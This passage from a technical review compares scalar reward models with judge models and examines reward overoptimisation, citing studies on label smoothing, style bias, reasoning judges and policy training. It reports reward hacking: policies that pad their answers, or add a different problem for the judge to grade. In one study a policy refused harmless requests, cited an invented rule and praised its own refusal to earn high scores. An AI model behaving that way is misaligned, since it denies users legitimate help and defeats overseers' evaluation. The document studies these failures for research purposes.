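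### GRAM and the effect of the loss

GRAM, the pairwise judge built by Wang and colleagues, shows how little the loss itself separates the two designs. Its label smoothing gives the wrong verdict a small share ε of the target probability. Write d for the correct verdict's logit minus the wrong one's. The smoothed loss is

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(d) − ε · log σ(−d)

Since log σ(−d) = log σ(d) − d, this simplifies to

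loss = −log σ(d) + ε · d

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large gaps. On separable data, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, but the smoothed loss has a minimum at d = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for GRAM's setting of ε = 0.1.

A developer could add the same term to a scalar model's loss, so this benefit isn't specific to judges. The term also has the same drawback as the output penalty proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, since it drives the quality weight to zero when every winner has bullet points.

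Wang and colleagues trained scalar reward models and judges from the same Llama models on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The judges wrote no reasoning. The table shows static accuracy on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback and on RewardBench, which differs from the training data.

| Model | 8B: Unified-Feedback | 8B: RewardBench | 3B: Unified-Feedback | 3B: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
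| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Scalar with added text loss | 72.7% | 77.4% | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Judge | 66.8% | 80.0% | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Judge with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% | 70.6% | 83.6% |

Switching from a score to a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench by about 6 points at both model sizes and lowered it on Unified-Feedback by 2.5 to 3 points. The two training losses have nearly the same form, so they can't explain much of this. Wang and colleagues suggest that judging two answers in one long input is a harder task, which discourages overfitting. The results could also come from comparing the answers side by side or from keeping the pretrained output layer, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

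Label smoothing alone added only 0.7 and 0.2 points on RewardBench, although the paper calls it critical to GRAM. GRAM's first training stage uses a likelihood loss on pairs of answers without preference labels. This stage seems to matter more, since GRAM scored over 4 points higher than the judge with only label smoothing. The unlabelled answers came from the same dataset with the labels removed, so GRAM improved without a new source of text.

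This first stage also reduces the need for labels, as classical theory predicts for a learner that models its inputs. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, a reward model without the first stage reached 56.5% accuracy. One first trained to generate the answers in 100,000 general pairs reached 71.6%. Accuracy was still 67.4% when those pairs contained no summaries, so most of the gain carried over from other kinds of text. It rose to 74.7% when the pairs were all summaries.

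### Judges and reworded answers

Razin and colleagues extended their analysis of reworded answers to judges that use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. They again froze the hidden representations and calculated how one training step on a winner w and a loser l changes the reward of a third answer, y. If the judge puts all its probability on "Yes" and "No", their formula reduces to

change in r(y) ≈ 2η · p(1 − p) · [ (1 − p_w) · ⟨h(y), h(w)⟩ − p_l · ⟨h(y), h(l)⟩ ]

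Here η is the learning rate, and p, p_w and p_l are the current probabilities of "Yes" for y, the winner and the loser, respectively. The reward of y rises when its representation resembles the winner's and falls when it resembles the loser's. As in a scalar model, the exact words affect the reward only through the representation. The analogy with a scalar model is weaker if the judge gives much of its probability to other tokens, because resembling the loser can then raise the reward.

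The experiments supported this analysis. Judges ranked the paraphrased stock answers perfectly, whereas implicit reward models had nearly always failed. Judges were also more robust to rewording than implicit models on the chat data. Razin and colleagues describe the judges' results as analogous to those of scalar models, so the experiments favor both designs over implicit reward models but give no reason to prefer a verdict to a score.

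### What does written reasoning add?

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested four designs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with questions from 14 subjects, including law, health and mathematics. Two designs were scalar models and two were judges that wrote out a check. Within each type, one model assessed the whole solution and the other assessed it step by step. They trained all four from the same language model, which had 14 billion parameters in the main experiment, using labels that marked solutions or steps as correct or incorrect.

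Lee and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of several solutions to a question. The judge of whole solutions did best overall and improved the results in every subject. The two scalar models were about equal, and the step-by-step judge was worse than both. The ranking was the same with two 8-billion-parameter models. On separate medical and legal tests, both judges beat both scalar models when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions.

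Writing a check is evidently not enough, since both judges wrote one and only one did well. A model that assesses a solution step by step can reject a correct solution because it misjudged one step. If it judges each step correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it passes a correct 5-step solution 90% of the time but a correct 20-step solution only 67% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the error of step-by-step models grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

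Step-by-step models also tend to reject solutions that contain a mistake and later correct it. Such solutions made up 15.3% of a mathematics test set with human labels for each step. Models that judged the whole solution handled them better. To check whether these models relied only on the final answer, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. Accuracy fell sharply for both the scalar model and the judge. It fell more with 7 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion, which suggests that larger models relied more on the reasoning in a solution.

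Lee and colleagues' filter for training checks also hurt the step-by-step judge. The filter kept a check only if it agreed with the label of every step, which is harder for long solutions, so it removed many checks of long solutions. The judge therefore trained mostly on short solutions but was tested on longer ones.

When Lee and colleagues trained each model on a single subject instead of all 14, the scalar models lost much more accuracy than the judges. A likely cause is that the scalar models learned from bare labels, whereas the judges learned from explanations written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model more than twice the size of the largest judge. The result resembles the classical finding that generative learners need less data, but it must have a different cause, because none of these models learned how correct and incorrect solutions are distributed.

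The result is hard to interpret mainly because the winning judge wrote out its reasoning, learned from a larger model and sampled ten checks per solution. The study included no comparison judge that skipped the reasoning, so the effects of these advantages can't be separated. The winning judge took 0.0571 seconds per solution, about 114 times as long as the 0.0005 seconds a scalar model took. Lee and colleagues recommend scalar models when time or computing power is short.

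### Better pairs for scalar models

Scalar models can also learn from a stronger model. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, trained scalar reward models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B as the teacher. In the usual method, the teacher only labels which of two answers is better. RM-Distiller makes three additions:

- The teacher edits a rejected answer just enough to fix its faults, so the new pair differs in quality but hardly in length or style.
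- The teacher scores both answers, and the reward model learns to match the gap between the scores.
- The reward model keeps its language-model head and also learns to reproduce the teacher's own answers.

With GPT-4o as the teacher, matching the score gap raised the RewardBench average from 70.3% to 72.7%. The edited pairs raised it to 76.8%, and the text loss raised it to 79.5%.

On EvalBiasBench, which tests whether superficial features mislead reward models, ordinary training with GPT-4o's labels gave 30.0% accuracy, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The full method raised this to 57.5%, only slightly better than guessing. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.8%. All of these models output a score, so much of the weakness came from the training data and objective.

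Results on RM-Bench help separate the effect of training from that of the base model. Style favours the better answer in the benchmark's easy pairs and the worse answer in its hard pairs. The prompted judges in the table were not trained as reward models.

| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted as a judge | 69.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, scalar, GPT-4o's labels only | 91.9% | 13.6% |
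| Qwen2.5-3B, scalar, RM-Distiller with GPT-4o | 86.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, scalar, existing high-quality labels | 81.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted as a judge | 74.7% | 54.1% |

Training the small model on GPT-4o's labels raised its accuracy on easy pairs by 22 points and lowered it on hard pairs by 21. The model had mainly learned to follow style. Two randomly chosen models had written the answers in each training pair, so the answers often differed in length and formatting as well as quality. Training with the same loss on existing high-quality pairs produced a scalar model that beat the prompted judge on both easy and hard pairs. The choice of training pairs therefore changed accuracy on hard pairs by about 30 points without any change in the read-out.

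The base model matters too. Among the prompted judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B were 14 to 20 points more accurate on hard pairs than the 3-billion-parameter model. Comparing a large prompted judge with a small scalar model is therefore weak evidence of which design is better. Even the large judges scored close to chance on these pairs, which fits the description of prompted judges in *RightDiff* (2026) as prone to stylistic shortcuts.

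A scalar model can outperform the judge used to train it. On IFBench, which tests how well a reward model judges whether an answer follows instructions, GPT-4o scored 50.8% as a prompted judge and its 3-billion-parameter student scored 57.9%.

### Where scalar models fail

Features other than length and formatting also mislead scalar models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one designed to look convincing. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers prepared the good answers, a language model introduced one specific flaw into each, such as unsupported authority, a gap in reasoning or excessive agreement with the user, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones. The other pairs come from an existing benchmark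 and include polished answers that are wrong or off-topic.

Eight public scalar models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs overall, but every model scored below 70% on at least one of the 13 types of flaw. When the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21.4% of the time.

The largest model, InternLM2-reward with 20 billion parameters, came third with 79.9%, behind models with 8 billion (84.1%) and 3 billion (82.8%). Liu and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't solve the problem. But the 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2-reward scored only 70.0%, so size may help within a model family. The 20-billion-parameter model beat each of the two leaders on six types of flaw and did worse on five. Its lower average came from off-topic answers, which suggests that differences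 in training data mattered more than size.

Scalar models do have one practical advantage in that their linear head is easy to edit. In HARVE, Liu and colleagues take pairs that fool the model and measure how the hidden representation shifts from the good answer to the flawed one. They then remove the part of the head's weight vector that lies along those shifts. Without further training, this improved accuracy on the targeted types of flaw by more than 20 points on average. The network's features must already have distinguished many of these answers, but the head had been weighting those features badly.

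The benchmark did not include any judge models, so it shows that scalar models are fragile without showing that judges are less so.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers can check the reasons a judge gives in a written judgment, and those reasons are often poor. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 language models to compare pairs of answers and list their main reasons. Human experts had already explained their own choices for the same pairs, and another model counted how many of the experts' reasons appeared in each list. Even the best models listed only about 40% of the experts' reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini listed almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons.

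A judge that writes out its reasoning can still rely on surface cues. In one example, the user wanted short advertisements within a length limit. o3-mini chose the right answer, but it gave credit for emojis and for a heading that described the ads as within the limit, and it never checked the length. It found none of the experts' four reasons, whereas o3 found three. A single case can't show how often this happens.

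*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom produces the right number. A judge choosing between two answers, however, can guess and be right half the time. If it finds the real reason in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 80%, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

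Both studies count a reason as correct only if it matches what a human wrote. *Judging the Justification* points out that a different reason can also be valid, so the true rate of unsound judgments may be lower than reported. The reasons a judge states also may not be the ones that determined its verdict. These studies don't show that judges reason worse than scalar models, since scalar models give no reasons to check.

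Rewarding only the verdict makes the problem worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that agreement with the experts' reasons fell during such training. It instead multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a correct verdict with no valid reason earned nothing. Agreement was then 37%, compared with 25% under verdict-only training. Accuracy also rose by 3 points on RM-Bench, to 87.1%, and by 7 points on JudgeBench, another test of judge models, to 82.0%. This method needs human explanations as well as labels, but most preference datasets contain only labels.

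## Which kind holds up when a policy is optimised against it?

Theory gives no reason to expect a reward that is generative in the classical sense to withstand optimisation better than a discriminative one. The experiments so far compare only discriminative designs. In most of these experiments, larger reward models hold up longer. Judge models have at most a modest advantage over scalar ones, and accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts which reward model will train the best policy.

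Policy training breaks the assumption that test examples resemble the training examples, because it changes which answers the reward model has to score. Suppose a reward model gives every answer the same score except for one odd type, which it overrates by 3 points. The reference model produces this type once in a million answers, so a test set of a few thousand pairs will almost certainly contain no examples of it. But the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). The odd type then makes up 2% of the policy's answers at β = 0.3, 77% at β = 0.2 and nearly all of them at β = 0.1.

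### What each design does with unfamiliar text

As in the earlier French example, a preference loss leaves the weight of any feature that never varies within the training pairs at its arbitrary starting value. This does no harm on a test set where the feature doesn't vary either. But a policy can vary the feature, and a linear head's score then keeps rising in one direction because nothing in the training data limits the increase.

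A judge's probability of "Yes" can't exceed 1, which limits how far it can overrate an answer, but this offers little protection when β is small. At β = 0.05, a gap of 1 between two answers' scores multiplies the policy's odds of giving the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 500 million.

A density-ratio reward is no safer by itself. In a task with short answers, suppose a strange piece of text has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the model of preferred answers and 10⁻¹⁵ under the model of rejected ones. Its reward is log 1,000, or 6.9, while the reward for the real quality cue from the earlier examples is only 0.85. Both models give the text a tiny probability, but the ratio discards that information. Neither model trained on anything similar, so both probabilities are extrapolations, and the reward depends only on the difference between them.

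Protection against the strange text has to come from the density itself, for instance through the penalty for leaving the reference model. If the reference model matches the distribution of rejected answers and β is 1, the optimal policy is exactly the distribution of preferred answers, and it produces the strange text once in a trillion attempts. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the text's weight by 10³⁰, and the policy produces almost nothing else. The same penalty also protects a scalar reward model, so it isn't an advantage of the density ratio.

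Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the reward was learned. They assume only that the learned and true rewards have a known correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. The two rewards may differ by any amount on behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so the guarantee covers only policies that avoid such behaviour. If m is the new policy's average learned reward, then

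true improvement ≥ ρ · m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

Rewards are measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's answers, minus 1. With ρ = 0.9 and m = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.59 if χ² is 1.5. If χ² is 10, the formula gives −0.41, so it no longer rules out a loss.

The χ² divergence rises much more than KL when a policy favours answers that are rare under the reference model. If a policy writes a one-in-a-million type of answer 10% of the time and otherwise matches the reference model, the KL divergence is only about 1.1, but χ² is about 10,000. A policy can therefore stay within a modest KL limit and still have no useful guarantee.

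### Can a model of text recognise unfamiliar answers?

A developer could use a generative learner's two models to reject any answer that both give a low probability, such as the answer in French. This check fails if unfamiliar text gets a high probability, as unfamiliar images sometimes do in experiments.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses cases in which deep generative models give unfamiliar datasets a higher likelihood than their own training data. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduces the failure with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token. After training on photographs of animals and vehicles, the model gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood. *Entropic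 Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is especially common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a log-probability of −10.5. A typical sequence has about 90 heads and a log-probability near −32.5. Yet all heads occurs only once in about 38,000 trials, because far more sequences have about 90 heads. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the likelihood is typical, which flags values that are too high as well as too low. Their test detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

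The same applies to text. A phrase repeated fifty times can be more probable per token than anything a person would write, so a probability threshold would accept it.

### How far can a policy go before quality falls?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation using a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judgment. They treated its scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On 90,000 of these pairs they trained scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

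In both cases, the gold reward rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves followed

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every reward model size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak, which is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 (invented values) raises the peak from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to 106.

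More comparisons also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

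Gao and colleagues also show that random error in the learned reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both Gaussian, with variances of 4 and 1. Selecting answers with a higher learned reward then raises the true reward by an average of 0.8 points per point of learned reward, however far the selection goes. For the true reward to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as growing on unusual answers.

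In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point but didn't lead to better answers at the same distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Implicit reward models show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

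With weak penalties, policies often reached their best quality after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' rewards, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

In smaller models, the implicit reward also correlated more strongly with answer length. But correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that the policies were exploiting other features too.

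### Scalar models and judges in the same policy training

*RRC* has one of the cleanest comparisons of the two read-outs, because its scalar models and judges start from the same Llama models, learn from the same 40,500 preference labels, and are used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with the same algorithm. The judge's reward is the probability that a new answer beats a reference answer from the current policy. The table shows the trained policies' scores on three chat benchmarks and two tests of knowledge and mathematics.

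| Benchmark | 3B scalar | 3B judge | 8B scalar | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2 | 30.5 | 31.4 | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| ArenaHardV2 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| WildBench | 48.7 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 48.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 51.4 |
| MATH-500 | 42.6 | 44.8 | 42.0 | 41.2 |

The smaller judge was slightly better than the scalar model on all five benchmarks, but the larger one was worse on three. The judges had ranked fixed pairs much more accurately than the scalar models, but most of that advantage disappeared in policy training. The judges had also learned from written explanations that the scalar models never received.

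*RRC* attributes the loss to how verdicts are converted into numbers. After a judge writes out its reasoning, its verdict probability is often close to 0 or 1, so it barely reflects how much better one answer is. Counting how many reference answers a new answer beats raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's AlpacaEval2 result from 35.8 to 39.4, and taking a majority vote over eight verdicts raised it to 41.3. The main comparison doesn't include a scalar model with ranking-based rewards, so the gain may come from ranking rather than from the judge.

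*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the read-outs for image generation, using two 8-billion-parameter reward models that scored one image at a time. One used a linear head and the other the probability of "yes", and both were trained mainly with the Bradley–Terry loss. People then checked whether the trained generators' images showed what the prompt described. One generator scored 71.6 when trained with the "yes" model and 70.8 with the linear head, and another scored 81.0 and 80.7. Adding a good reference image for the reward model to compare with each image raised the scores to 73.0 and 81.6. These further gains of 1.4 and 0.6 points were larger than the 0.8 and 0.3 points gained by changing the read-out.

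They also trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters. With the stronger generator, Seedream-3.0, the human score rose from 74.1 without a reward model to 74.9 with the smallest judge and 84.8 with the largest. Video results also improved with judge size.

Wu and colleagues present the larger judges as resistant to exploitation, based on how much the reward varies late in training. But low variance can mean that the generator has collapsed to near-identical images with high rewards, that most images are good, or that the judge's probabilities are all close to 1. High variance doesn't prove that the reward tracks quality either. The human scores are better evidence that larger judges help, but they measure only how well images match their prompts and don't show whether quality peaked earlier in training.

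The largest difference between a scalar model and a judge comes from work on a chatbot for emotional support. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter scalar model, on the same preference data as their own 32-billion-parameter judge. The scalar model was more accurate on fixed pairs, at 98.0% against 93.3% on familiar data and 78.3% against 69.0% on unfamiliar data. The gap is partly due to a stricter test for the judge, which had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders.

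During policy training, the scalar model soon rewarded length above all, and answers grew until they reached the maximum length allowed. Preferred answers in the training data were usually longer, so the model had learned to use length as a proxy for quality. With the judge, the reward rose steadily without a runaway increase in length.

The judge and the scalar model differed in more than their read-out. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a yes-or-no reward, and the policy also trained on a second reward for sounding human. When Zhang and colleagues gave the scalar model a reference answer too, exploitation began after about 4,000 samples instead of 3,000. A yes-or-no reward also delayed it. Part of the judge's advantage therefore came from how the developers used it, although these changes did not stop the policy from exploiting the scalar model.

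*SHE* (2025) ran a smaller test on online shopping search results and found almost no difference between the two kinds. The scalar model raised the policy's accuracy score by 0.27 points, and the judge raised it by 0.62 points, to 77.66.

Judges can fail just as badly as scalar models. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies trained on mathematics learned to add a different problem to their answers, and the judge assessed that problem instead of the assigned one. The policies earned nearly perfect rewards while their accuracy fell almost to zero.

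### Does it help if the judge reasons first?

Raychev and colleagues studied this question for creative writing. Both designs are judge models, so the experiment doesn't compare judges with scalar models. Answer-only judges gave a verdict immediately and learned from the correct verdicts with a log-loss. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict.

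The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes on 21,000 pairs of stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It labelled the training pairs for smaller judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the judges and policies were Qwen3 models. A small judge chose between each policy's stories, and the policy trained on those choices with online DPO.

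On fixed pairs, reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The table gives the lead of the policy trained with the answer-only judge, according to the gold model.

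| Policy size | Judge size | Lead at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals do not account for variation between training runs, and in three settings they include zero.

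Policies trained by answer-only judges also kept more of their gains. They lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, while policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. An 8-billion-parameter policy with a reasoning judge of that size peaked after about 130 steps, while a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 320. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

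Larger judges helped even when bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average gold rating of the five best checkpoints was 1,467 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, at 1,488 against 1,437. Weakening the DPO penalty also raised the gold rating over the range tested, so these policies were probably still too close to the reference model for a tighter limit to help.

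The advantage of answer-only judges depends on the gold model, which was itself an answer-only judge. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from both kinds of policy. It picked the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is no clear preference. High gold ratings could also hide a loss of variety. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line.

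Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking on general instructions. Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it gives a score. Policies exploited every answer-only judge they trained, up to 14 billion parameters. With larger answer-only judges, the policies' gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, gold scores kept rising.

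Those high scores did not reflect good answers. The researchers read over 100 outputs of one such policy and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them and added a note praising the refusal. The gold model gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to catch the trick. The policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a standard baseline when GPT-4.1 was the judge. If the gold model shares a weakness with the training judge, an overoptimised policy can still score well.

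The two studies may disagree because their judges learned to reason in different ways. Liu and colleagues first trained their successful reasoning judges to reproduce the gold model's reasoning. When they skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, policies exploited the reasoning judges too. In both studies, the judges that most resembled the gold model did best. Neither result shows which kind of judge would train policies that people would rate higher.

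### Why static accuracy is a poor guide

Two reward models with the same accuracy on a test set can affect a policy very differently. Suppose the first errs at random on 10% of pairs. Its errors make training noisier, but the policy still moves in the right direction. The second errs on exactly the pairs where the worse answer is padded with extra text, which make up 10% of the test set. Each of these errors rewards padding, so the policy pads more and such pairs become more common. If they reach 60% of new pairs, the second reward model's accuracy falls from 90% to 40%.

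Raychev and colleagues make the same point about DPO. How much a wrong label changes the policy's update depends on the two answers, so the number of errors alone doesn't determine the harm. In one of their training runs, a reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of fixed pairs after 250 steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Across designs, a reward model's static accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained on it. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two for implicit reward models of the same size. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge had an agreement score of 87.8 with the gold model, compared with 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet the gold model's reward fell for policies trained on the answer-only judge and rose for policies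 trained on the reasoning judge, though in at least one case the policy achieved this by deception.

A reward model can score higher on difficult test examples and still be worse for training a policy. Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models to recognise humanlike replies, one that read the conversation and one that read only the reply. On hand-picked hard cases, the reply-only model scored 90.6% and the other scored 31.3%. But only the lower-scoring model was usable for training, because the policy severely exploited the reply-only model by learning to write natural-sounding replies that ignored logical consistency.

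Accuracy on unfamiliar data may be a better guide than accuracy on familiar data. When Wu and colleagues replaced a 2-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one, accuracy on familiar image pairs fell from 69.4% to 65.4%, but accuracy on unfamiliar pairs rose from 69.6% to 71.9% and the generator's human score rose from 75.3 to 79.5. Accuracy on unfamiliar data isn't reliable either, since the scalar model in *Echo-N1* had good accuracy on unfamiliar pairs and the policy still exploited it through response length.

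A fixed test set can't contain the answers that a future policy will write. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which trained a reasoning model, tried to remove its judge's preference for long answers before policy training by using more varied data and adversarial examples. Policies often exploited length anyway, so it also monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better.
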